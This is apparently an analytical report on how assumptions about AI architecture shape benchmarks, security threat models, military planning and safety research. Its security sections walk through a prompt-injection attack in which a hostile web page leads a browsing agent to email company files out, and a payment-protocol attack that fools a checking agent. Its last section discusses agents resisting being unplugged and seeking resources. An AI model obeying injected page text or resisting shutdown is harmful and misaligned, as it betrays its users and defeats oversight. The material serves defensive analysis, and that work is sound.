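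Scores on the benchmark are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 98.5% for OpenAI's model.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the tasks need more steps, the rules depend more on context, and trying huge numbers of possible answers is less likely to work. Panels of people solved every task, while the average individual scored 60%. These are the scores that Vahdati and colleagues report for some of the systems tested on both:

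| System | Approach | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects (2024 and 2025 entries) | Smaller models, adapted to the puzzles at test time | 53.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | LLM trained to reason | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM trained to reason | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | LLM trained to reason, with extra computation | 96% | 84.6% |

Vahdati and colleagues conclude that every approach's score falls by a factor of two to three between the benchmarks, and that all of them therefore share a basic weakness in combining rules. Their figures don't support this for the best LLMs. The ARChitects' score fell by a factor of more than three, but Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its score and Deep Think about an eighth.

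They also argue that leading models narrowed the gap only by spending far more. But Deep Think's cost per task less than doubled, from $7.17 on the first benchmark to $13.62 on the second. The competition entries support their argument better, since these had to run on limited hardware and the best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. All these figures date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer models have probably done better.

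Supporters of LLMs can say that systems of a familiar type passed a test that was supposed to need something new. Critics can say that Chollet was right about size, because scores rose only when systems began to do much more work on each puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues favour the second reading and emphasise refinement, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries again. The company Poetiq, for example, put a refinement program around Gemini 3 Pro and reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per task.

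Some very small systems also did well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its internal state, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. CompressARC reached 20–34% with 76,000. These results show that good design can make up for a much smaller size on this kind of puzzle, but neither system does much else.

The scores did not end the argument because both readings are partly right. Larger models were not enough by themselves, but the systems that succeeded were still large pretrained models. Vahdati and colleagues add that they cannot tell how much of the larger models' gains came from better reasoning and how much from training on similar puzzles. In any case, the benchmarks mainly provide evidence about how to train a model and how long to let it work. A system could score 98% on grid puzzles whether or not it had separate layers for planning and memory.

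### Expert opinion on scaling

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of researchers. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That is a large majority, but the wording was ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured a bigger network trained on more text, and others may have included reasoning training, tools and memory. Systems have improved a great deal since then, as shown by the ARC results and by tests from METR, a research organisation. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. These models had new kinds of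 training as well as more computing power, so a sceptic from the survey could still say that scaling alone did not produce the trend.

RAND, a US policy research organisation, reviewed the wider debate in April 2026. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe whether scaling will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in the field. (LLMs drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

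One camp points out that deep learning systems have improved predictably with more data and computation over several orders of magnitude, and sees no reason in principle for this to stop. The other camp expects a plateau, either because its members think current systems lack abilities such as causal reasoning or because the supply of good human text is finite. By one estimate, developers will exhaust that supply between 2026 and 2032. A stronger version of the plateau view is that current systems could not invent the architectures that would succeed them, so people would have to.

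Sarma and colleagues propose to settle the dispute by watching models whose training costs $10 billion or more. If these models can handle unfamiliar problems, causal questions and long tasks, the first camp gains support, and if they remain brittle, the second does. The results would be good evidence about whether progress continues, but less useful for choosing an architecture, because the camps overlap. The first allows for tool use and "incremental architectural improvements", while the moderate members of the second, including LeCun, expect better architectures within deep learning to close the gap. If a successful system had ten times the computation and a new way of handling memory, both camps could cite it as support for their view.

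Forecasts of when AGI will arrive help even less. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap came mostly from how the question was asked. Two researchers could also give the same date while expecting completely different systems.

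### Describing architectures in category theory

If test scores and opinions can't settle which architecture is right, it might help to state precisely how the designs differ. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) try to do this with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the connections between them and how those connections combine.

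They describe each architecture in three layers. The syntax layer specifies which operations exist and which ones can feed into others. The knowledge layer specifies what kinds of knowledge the agent can store and how it can change them. The constraint layer sets conditions that any working version must meet. Their example of syntax is a car assembly line, where workers cannot fit a wheel before the axle is in place. Whether a person or a robot tightens the bolts does not change that order.

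RL has a simple syntax in this scheme. If *S* is the state of the world, *A* an action, *E* the resulting experience and Θ everything the agent has learned, there are three operations:

- Policy: *S*, Θ → *A*
- Interaction: *S*, *A* → *E*
- Update: Θ, *E* → Θ

A self-adjusting thermostat could fit the same diagram as an RL agent, so the constraints have to distinguish them. An RL agent must learn estimates of expected future reward and base its choices on them. These estimates must also be consistent over time, so that the value of a situation matches the next reward plus the value of what follows.

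Q-learning, a standard RL method, meets these constraints with a table *Q* that has one entry for each action *a* in each state *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and reaching a new state *s*′, the agent changes the entry to

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

where *α* is the learning rate, *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. If the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 4, *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9, the new entry is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 3.6 − 2) = 3.3.

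The framework's other extreme is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, discards those that conflict with its observations, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A program of *L* bits starts with a weight proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so one of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining environments. No real computer can do this in full, so AIXI serves as a mathematical ideal.

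Drawn as a diagram, AIXI is hardly more complicated than RL, since both are a single loop of acting and updating. The knowledge layer is where they differ:

| | Basic RL | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for each action | The current state and what the agent has learned | The whole history and a prediction of what could follow |
| Stored knowledge | One undivided store | Past events, possible environments, a degree of belief in each, and a combined prediction |
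| Division into modules | Little | Little |

De los Riscos and colleagues therefore describe AIXI as low in modularity but very rich in what it can represent. Comparing architectures in these terms is better than comparing their diagrams, because architectures with similar diagrams can hold very different kinds of knowledge.

The working paper is still far from offering a method for choosing between designs. It lists theorems that would make the framework more useful, such as one that AIXI cannot be split into independent modules, but leaves their proofs to future work, along with the formal version of AIXI's constraints and any test against real performance. None of the four worked cases is an LLM agent. The paper's comparison also favours schema-based learning, in which an agent stores many separate, reusable pieces of knowledge. Corbacho and Arbib had developed that approach themselves,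 and they infer its advantages from the blueprint without measuring them.

Neural networks cause a more basic problem. An update to the Q-learning table changes only one entry. If a network replaces the table, an adjustment that improves one estimate usually shifts many others, so the update no longer exactly matches the one in the knowledge layer. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a looser kind of match, but they have not yet defined it. Until they do, the framework's strict version excludes most of the systems people would want to compare.

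### Constraints at several levels of description

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints that any general intelligence would need to meet. They include symbol grounding (a connection between words and the things they refer to), causal reasoning, having a body, and the ability to take part in institutions.

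Bakshi argues that these constraints belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another. The idea comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that economists can state laws about money even though coins, notes and bank records have no physical property in common, so economics cannot simply be rewritten as physics. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in architecture nor scaling alone can produce AGI.

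The conclusion doesn't follow, because one change to a network's training could improve several abilities even if scientists describe them in different terms. Similarly, economics may not reduce to physics, but a physical invention such as the telegraph changed how banks moved money. Bakshi also says that progress in LLMs has not led to progress in robot control. Yet the π<sub>0.5</sub> robot model, which competed with the V-JEPA 2 planners, was built on a network that had first learned from images and text.

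His main example of failed transfer is ARC-AGI. He says reasoning models did well on the first benchmark but scored only from single digits to about 24% on the second, ARC-AGI-2. His account does not include Deep Think's score of 84.6%, which came less than a year after ARC-AGI-2's release.

Bakshi makes five predictions and specifies what would refute each. The first is that progress in symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. That prediction fails if the rankings of at least ten leading model families on tests of the two abilities correlate above 0.7 within a year. Another is that no single innovation will bring significant gains on three constraints at two or more levels.

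Bakshi has not run any of these tests, and the first would be hard to interpret. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so the two rankings could agree closely even if neither ability helped the other. He recognises that shared training data causes a similar problem and asks for comparisons between model families, but families also differ in size. A fairer test would be to train one model specifically on grounding and compare its causal reasoning with that of an otherwise identical model. Even then, a positive result for Bakshi would show that designs built on one idea are incomplete but would not rank them.

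### Designs that developers keep private

All these comparisons are harder because researchers lack details about the systems they are comparing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers have also published less about their largest models.

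This secrecy kept outsiders from settling how o3 worked. When its ARC score came out, Chollet openly speculated that the model might be searching through many possible lines of reasoning, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through possible moves. If he was right, o3 was a step towards the kind of system he had called for. OpenAI's researchers described it more simply, as an LLM with more reinforcement learning. Both descriptions fitted the score, and nobody outside the company could check the code.

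Even a full description would not be enough to compare two companies' products, because they differ in data, size, training and harness. Researchers learn much more when they change one part and keep the rest the same. Mullick and Tüzün did this by swapping their memory categories, and Zhang and colleagues did it by varying the number of planning levels. Those experiments used small systems or added software around an existing model. If Sutton is right, the results may not carry over to the largest models. Only a few companies can afford to repeat the experiments at that scale.

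Open-weight models solve part of the problem, because outsiders can inspect and alter the finished network, as Nanda's group did with Qwen. But most developers of these models don't release their training data, so outsiders can't retrain the model with one part of its architecture changed.

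## How do assumed layers affect security and military analysis?

Security analysts and military planners cannot wait for researchers to agree on an architecture, because companies already run AI agents that need protection and armed forces decide years in advance what to buy. Analysts and planners therefore assume an architecture, and that assumption affects where they look for weaknesses and what they recommend.

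Security analysts work from a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, through which part and with what effect. One common method, Microsoft's STRIDE, starts from a diagram of the system's components and the data that flows between them. Analysts then look for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), disclosure of information, denial of service, and gaining unauthorized privileges.

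STRIDE works well when the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components stay fixed. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) argues that an agent built on an LLM has no such fixed boundaries. The model decides at runtime which tools to use, and therefore which boundaries the data will cross.

### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Ken Huang, a security specialist, designed a framework called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) for analysing threats to AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025). An analyst divides a system into seven layers, lists the threats in each, looks for attacks that cross between layers, rates the threats by likelihood and impact, and then plans defences.

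Suppose a company has a browsing agent that visits suppliers' websites, compares their prices and emails a summary to the purchasing manager. It keeps notes on suppliers and can search the company's files. The seven layers would apply to it like this:

| Layer | In the browsing agent | A threat that Huang lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The LLM that reads the pages and decides what to do next | Inputs crafted to make the model respond wrongly |
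| 2. Data operations | Saved pages, notes on suppliers and the index of company files | False or malicious data in the store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness, which builds the prompts and runs the tools | Malicious code in a software library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the agent and its browser | An intruder on one machine moves to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, activity logs and alerts | Altered logs that hide an attack |
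| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions, privacy rules and any AI used for security | An attacker evades the security AI |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The purchasing manager, the suppliers' sites and other agents | One agent impersonates another |

MAESTRO's layers lack the order that a stack needs, although Huang writes that each layer hides its complexity from the layers above, as in a network stack. The model is in layer 1, yet it cannot run without the servers in layer 4. Layer 6, which Huang calls "vertical", cuts across all the others. The framework also doesn't specify what passes between layers, beyond advising designers to use secure protocols. In practice, MAESTRO is a checklist sorted by part of the system, and it can still be useful as one.

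In June 2026, sixteen months after Huang's post, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expanded the framework to ten layers and opened it for peer review. The design comes from the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which puts infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge in layers 1–3; agency, environment and execution in layers 4–7; and governance and accountability in layers 8–10. A company that tagged its server faults "layer 4" in 2025 would have to renumber them, because infrastructure is now in layers 1–3.

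### How one hostile web page takes effect

Imagine that an attacker controls one of the pages the browsing agent visits, and puts text there that is meant for the agent and not for human readers. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attack could proceed like this:

1. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the prompt. So far the text is only data.
2. The model receives the manager's request and the page's text in one sequence of tokens. If it mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction, it may request something the manager never wanted, such as sending company files to an outside address.
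3. The harness receives a correctly formed request for a tool that the agent is allowed to use, and runs it. The files leave the company.
4. If the agent has also saved the attacker's text in its notes, the text can influence later tasks, even after the page has gone.

Every component worked as designed, and the attacker didn't steal a password or break into a server. The harness was the last component that could have prevented the harm, but it had no rule for distinguishing requests that served the manager from those that served the attacker.

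Leath and Huang describe much the same attack path through an assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The assistant had no permission check between the model's output and the tools. They trace the attack from MAESTRO's layer 1 through layer 3 to layer 4, and say the three layers had collapsed into "a single implicit trust domain".

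### Which layer does the attack belong to?

Under Huang's original list, the hostile page can be placed in several layers. The list assigns malicious data in the agent's stores to layer 2, inputs that fool the model to layer 1, and misuse of the agent's tools to layer 7. Leath and Huang put the tools' effects in layer 4. An analyst who wants a single label needs a rule for choosing one, and the label will depend on the rule.

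In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google design that lets LLM agents shop and pay on a person's behalf. The person's authorisation is a digitally signed record called a mandate. Signatures protect the mandate once it exists, but not the product descriptions, messages and tool results that the agent used to write it. The researchers found 48 threats, assigned them to MAESTRO layers and published the rules they used.

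They assigned a threat to layer 1 only if it depended on how the model behaves. They assigned threats that changed a tool's description or settings to layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on what was changed. Misleading text in a product catalogue therefore went into layer 1, because it exploits the model's response to what it reads. A misleading tool description went into layer 7. But they also explain that false tool descriptions work because the model gives them a lot of weight as instructions. That depends on the model's behaviour too, so another analyst could reasonably have put both threats in layer 1.

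Other studies differ in similar ways. Many agents publish an "agent card", a file that gives their address and abilities. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assigns a forged card to layers 3 and 4. Aviv and colleagues assign to layer 7 an attack in which a false card directs a shopping agent to an older, weaker version of the payment protocol. The attacks differ, but both begin when an agent trusts a false card.

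Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, first map their network-monitoring agent onto Huang's seven layers. But the "MAESTRO Layer(s)" column in their table of threats has entries such as "Perception + Action" and "Memory + Reasoning", which are not among the seven. They evidently found it more natural to describe the threats by mental functions, as cognitive architectures do, than by the official layer names.

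This matters when the labels determine who handles a report. Suppose the company with the browsing agent assigns layer 1 to the model's developer and layer 3 to its own engineers. Under Aviv and colleagues' rule, a report about the hostile page would go to the developer. But the remedy they recommend for the equivalent threat in AP2 lies mostly outside the model. The software should record where each piece of text came from and never let a merchant's text raise a spending limit or remove a restriction. The company's own engineers would have to build that.

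Aviv and colleagues sorted the 48 threats in their catalogue by what an attack corrupts first, such as the agent's context or the authority to sign, rather than by layer. This gave five families, which they divided into smaller groups whose members need the same kind of fix. This sorting is also a convention, since one attack can corrupt several things, but it gives an engineer a better idea of what to do next than a layer number does.

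A layer number also leaves out how the parts are connected. The researchers compared five ways to deploy AP2. In one, the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent use the same tool server, so an attacker who takes over that server can influence both sides of a sale. With separate servers, the same intrusion reaches only one side, although the fault would have the same layer number in both deployments.

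Their scores reflect some of this. Each threat gets a conventional severity rating *C* and a rating *A* for the risks that come with agents, such as autonomy and use of memory. Both run from 0 to 10, and the score is

0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2

where 0.97 is a small discount because the attacks are demonstrations and have not yet happened in real use. If an attacker reuses a payment authorisation in a system with a single agent, *C* is 8.9 and *A* is 4, which gives 6.3. In a system with several agents, they can all use the authorisation at once. This raises *A* to 5 and the score to 6.7. The change is small, but it comes entirely from the arrangement of the agents.

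### Do layered threat models find more faults?

Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue directly with STRIDE. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses an LLM to produce a STRIDE analysis, once for each of the five deployments. Another LLM proposed matches between the results and the catalogue. The researchers reviewed every match by hand, and two outside specialists reviewed the unmatched threats.

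| | Threats |
|---|---|
| In the MAESTRO-based catalogue | 48 |
| Fully matched by STRIDE-GPT | 19 |
| Partly matched | 13 |
| Not found by STRIDE-GPT | 16 |
| Found only by STRIDE-GPT | 0 |

The outside specialists agreed that all 16 missing threats were real and distinct from the rest. This is encouraging for MAESTRO, but it doesn't show how much the layers contributed. People who had studied the protocol closely wrote one list, and an automated tool produced the other in five runs. The researchers might have found just as many threats with a careful STRIDE analysis. The tool might also have found more with more runs, or with instructions based on MAESTRO. A fairer test would give similar teams the same system and the same amount of time, with half using the layers and half using STRIDE. The organisers would plant known faults in advance and score every team against those faults, rather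 than against a list produced by either method.

Leath and Huang make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. They added MAESTRO to TITO, a program that scans code for threats, and applied it to the assistant with five tools. TITO listed 9 threats among 24 assets and 169 data flows. They write that several findings analysts would usually rate as medium or minor became serious in light of how the agent used the component. This is plausible because a function that runs commands is more dangerous when an LLM chooses the commands. But they designed both the framework and the scanner, and they did not report what a comparable scan without MAESTRO would have missed. The scanner also covers only layers 1–3 in depth.

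Zambare and colleagues used a working prototype to test two of the threats they had identified. They replayed network traffic to overload the agent and altered the log files that served as its memory. Both attacks worsened the agent's performance, which confirms that the threats were real, but analysts could have thought of either one without a seven-layer model.

It is also unclear how consistently people apply the layers. Aviv and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate the severity of selected threats, and their ratings fell into the same band as the original in 111 of 120 cases, but the study did not ask them to assign layers. Given how much published studies differ, asking raters to do so would be a useful and easy experiment.

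### When safeguards share a weakness

Huang recommends defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. The arithmetic behind this is attractive. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three safeguards have in common, while the safeguards remain independent for the other 95%. The share that gets through is then

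0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as much. Adding more safeguards helps only if they do not have the same weakness:

| Safeguards | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a weakness to 5% of attacks in common | 5.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 5.0% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that stops 90% of whatever reaches it | 0.5% |

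Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem. In the second row, each safeguard stops slightly less than 90% of all attacks, because it never stops the shared 5%. If engineers improved each one until it stopped exactly 90% overall, about 5.0% of attacks would still get past all three, compared with 0.1% for three independent safeguards with the same individual scores. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to test the safeguards together and look at which attacks beat each one.

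These percentages are also averages over many attacks. An attacker who finds the shared weakness can use it every time, so the 5% rises to nearly 100%.

For the browsing agent, a designer might add a filter that checks pages for hidden instructions, train the model to ignore such instructions, and have a monitor review each tool request. On a MAESTRO diagram, these would probably appear in layers 2, 1 and 5 respectively, which makes them look independent. But the filter and the monitor may both be LLMs, perhaps even the same LLM as the agent. If so, a page that deceives one of them has a good chance of deceiving the others. A rule in ordinary code that lets the agent email only the purchasing manager does not have this weakness, because it never interprets the page. It would also prevent some legitimate uses of the agent, as such rules usually do.

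Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a failure of this kind in AP2. A user tells a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A second agent is supposed to check that the authorisation matches the user's request, but an update has changed its instructions, so it now accepts differences that seem justified in context. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80. The checking agent accepts this explanation. The user sees no warning, reads the same explanation and approves. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

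The system nominally had three safeguards: the checking agent, the user's approval and signature verification. The first two depended on the merchant's own explanation, and the third could show only that the user had signed. The researchers' remedy includes a fixed rule outside the model and a final check that rejects any maximum above the user's limit.

Overlap between safeguards can be measured. The same study tested a security scanner on 18 threats that the researchers had placed in their test systems. The scanner has three methods: inspecting the code, comparing what different agents expect from the same transaction, and trying attacks on a test copy. Used alone, and averaged over five runs, they missed 8, 10.8 and 14.8 of the 18 threats respectively. If the misses were independent, the number that all three overlooked should be about

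18 × (8/18) × (10.8/18) × (14.8/18) ≈ 3.9

The actual number was four, so there is no sign that the methods shared blind spots. Eighteen threats are too few to be sure, and the researchers built the test systems themselves. But the same calculation would work for any set of safeguards, and would be a better guide to the strength of a defence than the number of layers on a diagram. Two of the four overlooked threats involved manipulating what an agent reads, in one case through misleading text like the camera merchant's.

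### The Carnegie Mellon AI Stack

Military planners have also used layers to decide what to fund. Andrew Moore, Martial Hebert and Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University presented *The AI Stack* (2018) as a way to plan and prioritise investment in military AI. The stack starts with computing and devices, then moves up through managing very large amounts of data, machine learning, modelling, decision support, and planning and acting. These layers support autonomous systems and systems that help people, which are at the top. Ethics runs alongside all the layers. The US Army based its AI task force at the university the following year.

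The AI Stack is much less specific than 4D/RCS, the military vehicle design that set planning times and map ranges for each level. It is a toolbox that helps planners notice, for instance, that better sensors are of little use without the means to store and process their data. It assumes that AI is a collection of technologies that people combine for a purpose, and assumes nothing about AGI.

If AGI turned out to be one large model trained end to end, the advice to invest layer by layer would need to change for the middle layers. The same network might do the modelling, decision support and planning, so a military that funded a separate programme for each could pay three times for abilities that one model provides. The lower layers would be less affected, because even a single model needs chips, devices and data.

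### JASON on AGI and deep learning

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, completed *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* for the Department of Defense in January 2017. The study covers unclassified basic research, and most of the briefings behind it came from academics. It treats AGI and deep learning as largely separate subjects.

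JASON described AGI as a small research area that aims to build machines able to do any intellectual task a human can. It added the condition that an AGI could set long-term goals independently and sustain them. It wrote that by this standard existing autonomous weapons were not even a small step towards AGI, because they followed rules, however complicated. It also warned that "autonomous weapons" could confuse the public, since "autonomous" can mean either having free will or merely working automatically.

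Deep learning, by contrast, was in the middle of a revolution. JASON cited better-than-human results in some kinds of image recognition and AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. It attributed that victory to a combination of neural networks, search and reinforcement learning, and saw no breakthrough in general cognition. It concluded that these technologies "may impact AGI only modestly" and that AGI showed no signs of a similar revolution.

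The recommendations followed from this separation. JASON advised the department to keep its AGI research modest and to give significant support to AI that augments human abilities. It also recommended tracking and investing in the fastest-advancing areas of AI, including deep learning, and developing a proper discipline of AI engineering. It noted that none of the main elements of the department's strategy for a technological advantage depended on advances in AGI.

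Later developments undermined this separation. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a type of deep network, in June 2017, five months after the report. Transformers now underlie the systems that researchers most often measure against definitions of AGI, and these systems grew out of the field that JASON had expected to affect AGI only modestly. JASON was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. It thought policy held them back more than technology, but companies needed years of further engineering before they could run driverless taxis.

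Other parts of JASON's report have lasted much better. JASON expected deep learning to become a building block in larger, hybrid systems, which is a reasonable description of an LLM with a harness and tools. It also included a picture of people near a street musician and said that no system at the time could discuss whether one of them would put money in his tip bag, but that deep learning might one day make this possible with a large enough collection of data on human activity.

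JASON's best judgement was that deep learning is weak on the "ilities", which include reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability". It thought this was because networks approximate very complicated functions with millions of dimensions, and people have little intuition for how such an approximation will fail. Jointly trained systems still have this problem. The advice to develop AI engineering would be sound for any AGI that contained deep networks.

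Press coverage, such as ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, made the report sound more certain than it was. JASON did write that most computer scientists found claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed". But it relied mainly on a panel of AI researchers who saw no *imminent* threat and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

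JASON assumed that AGI would be a single machine with human-like general abilities and goals of its own, and that a specialist field would have to build it. If AGI can instead develop from large networks and the software around them, the recommendation for a separate, modest AGI budget no longer makes sense. The department would already be funding AGI research as deep learning, and a small AGI budget would understate its exposure. The recommendation to track the fastest-moving areas would have been much more useful, because it didn't depend on where AGI would come from.

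An LLM agent may do a wide range of tasks and choose its own intermediate steps while a person still supplies the goal. Such an agent might not be AGI under JASON's definition, but it could be under a definition based only on the range and quality of its work. A planner who waits for a machine that sets its own goals could miss most of the military effects of agents that work toward goals set by people.

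### RAND's five problems

By 2025, defence analysts were taking AGI seriously. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that March, Jim Mitre of RAND presented five problems that he and Joel Predd had described in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that give a sudden military advantage, shift power between countries more gradually, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent entity, or make the world less stable as countries compete for it.

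Mitre and Predd do not commit themselves to one form of AGI. They stress how uncertain its development is, and recommend judging any strategy against all five problems, because a measure that helps with one can make another worse. But each problem is most serious under particular assumptions about what AGI will be, and the measures a government might take depend on those assumptions:

| Problem | Form of AGI that makes it most serious | A possible response | When the response would work less well |
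|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One model that a single country controls | Build it first and protect it from theft | Several countries have similar models |
| Shifts in power | Many copies working throughout an economy | Adopt it widely and train people to use it | The best model stays in one secure facility |
| Weapons made by non-experts | Copies that almost anyone can use | Restrict access and monitor use | The model's weights are already public |
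| Artificial entities with agency | A single strategic actor with its own goals | Prepare ways to detect, contain and shut it down | Harm comes from many separate systems that people direct |
| Instability | One model that seems likely to give its owner a lasting lead | Reassure rivals and agree on limits | Nobody can verify where the copies are |

RAND's approach is more cautious than JASON's, since a planner who uses all five problems is less likely to be unprepared if a guess about architecture is wrong. But it doesn't determine which measures to fund first. That requires judging how likely each form is, and the evidence on architectures is of little help.

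*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a plan that depends heavily on advanced AI taking one form. It argues that countries would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain control through a far more capable AI, and that this threat could deter all of them from trying, somewhat as nuclear weapons deter attack. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. The plan is most plausible if the dangerous system needs a few very large facilities that other countries can find. If a finished model could run in thousands of ordinary data centres, or if improvements came mainly from better software around existing models, there might be no single target worth attacking. A government would then have more reason to invest in defending its own systems than in threatening a rival's.

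The choice between different models and copies of one model also matters for ordinary military purchases. Suppose an army has ten reconnaissance vehicles, and 5% of camouflage patterns fool the model that identifies objects. If each vehicle had a different model and the models failed independently, a given pattern would have a 0.05<sup>10</sup> chance of fooling all ten, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten ran copies of the same model and saw the pattern under the same conditions, the chance would be about 5%. As with the three safeguards, a second vehicle with the same model is therefore a poor check on the first, although copies are cheaper to buy, test and update.

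## How do assumed architectures affect AI safety analysis?

AI safety researchers study how a system might do harm, whether because an attacker uses it, it makes a mistake, or it pursues a goal that nobody intended. Much of their work is about systems more capable than today's, so they have to assume how those systems will be organised. Four assumptions are common: that a system's goals will be in a separate part, that engineers can separate prediction from action, that AGI will be a collection of systems, and that people will be able to read a system's reasoning before it acts.

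### Goals in a separate part

In LeCun's proposed agent, designers would write some of the costs by hand, in the part of the cost module that learning cannot change. In later talks LeCun called such designs "objective-driven AI" and described guardrails as costs that every plan has to satisfy, whatever task the user sets. A household robot might have a guardrail against swinging its arm near a person while holding a knife.

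LeCun's design is attractive because a user could not talk the agent out of a guardrail. An LLM's good behaviour comes from training that adjusts the whole network, and an unusual prompt may lead to behaviour that the training didn't cover. LeCun's planner would apply the same costs to every plan, including plans for tasks that nobody foresaw. Engineers would also know where to inspect or correct the agent's goals.

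Guardrails work only if the architecture has a place to apply them and every action passes through it. An end-to-end network may have no such place, because the numbers that influence its choices also serve other functions. LeCun's design has one, but in Mode-1 the trained policy bypasses it and acts without predicting or scoring the result. The policy learns from plans that satisfied the guardrails, but its actions may violate them in an unfamiliar situation, and nothing checks for this.

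The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar division, based on the brain. In his account, a large Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. A much smaller Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, pain and some social instincts, and its signals train the rest of the brain to prefer some outcomes to others. Byrnes has guessed that the human drives would take between a few hundred and a few thousand lines of code. If AGI is organised the same way, its designers will have to write the equivalent program, and nobody yet knows what it should contain.

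LeCun suggested giving an agent intrinsic costs resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes objected that all three give the agent reasons to resist control. For example, an agent that treats a low battery as a cost does better if nobody can unplug it. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so agents with quite different goals may all pursue them.

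LeCun had already given a partial answer. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate, and that evolution gave some animals this drive for particular reasons. This is a good reply to the claim that an intelligent machine would want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, in which the agent seeks power only because it is useful for other goals.

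LeCun also briefly mentioned costs that would make the agent care about people. Byrnes guessed that human raters would score video of people for signs such as happiness and praise, and engineers would train a network to reproduce the scores, then put it in the cost module without further training. He pointed out that the network might give an excellent score to a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine for keeping the drip running. The training video would contain nothing like this, so nobody could be sure how the network would score it. The critic, which estimates future costs, would have the same problem with unfamiliar situations. Because the planner searches for whatever scores best, it would tend to find situations that either network scored wrongly.

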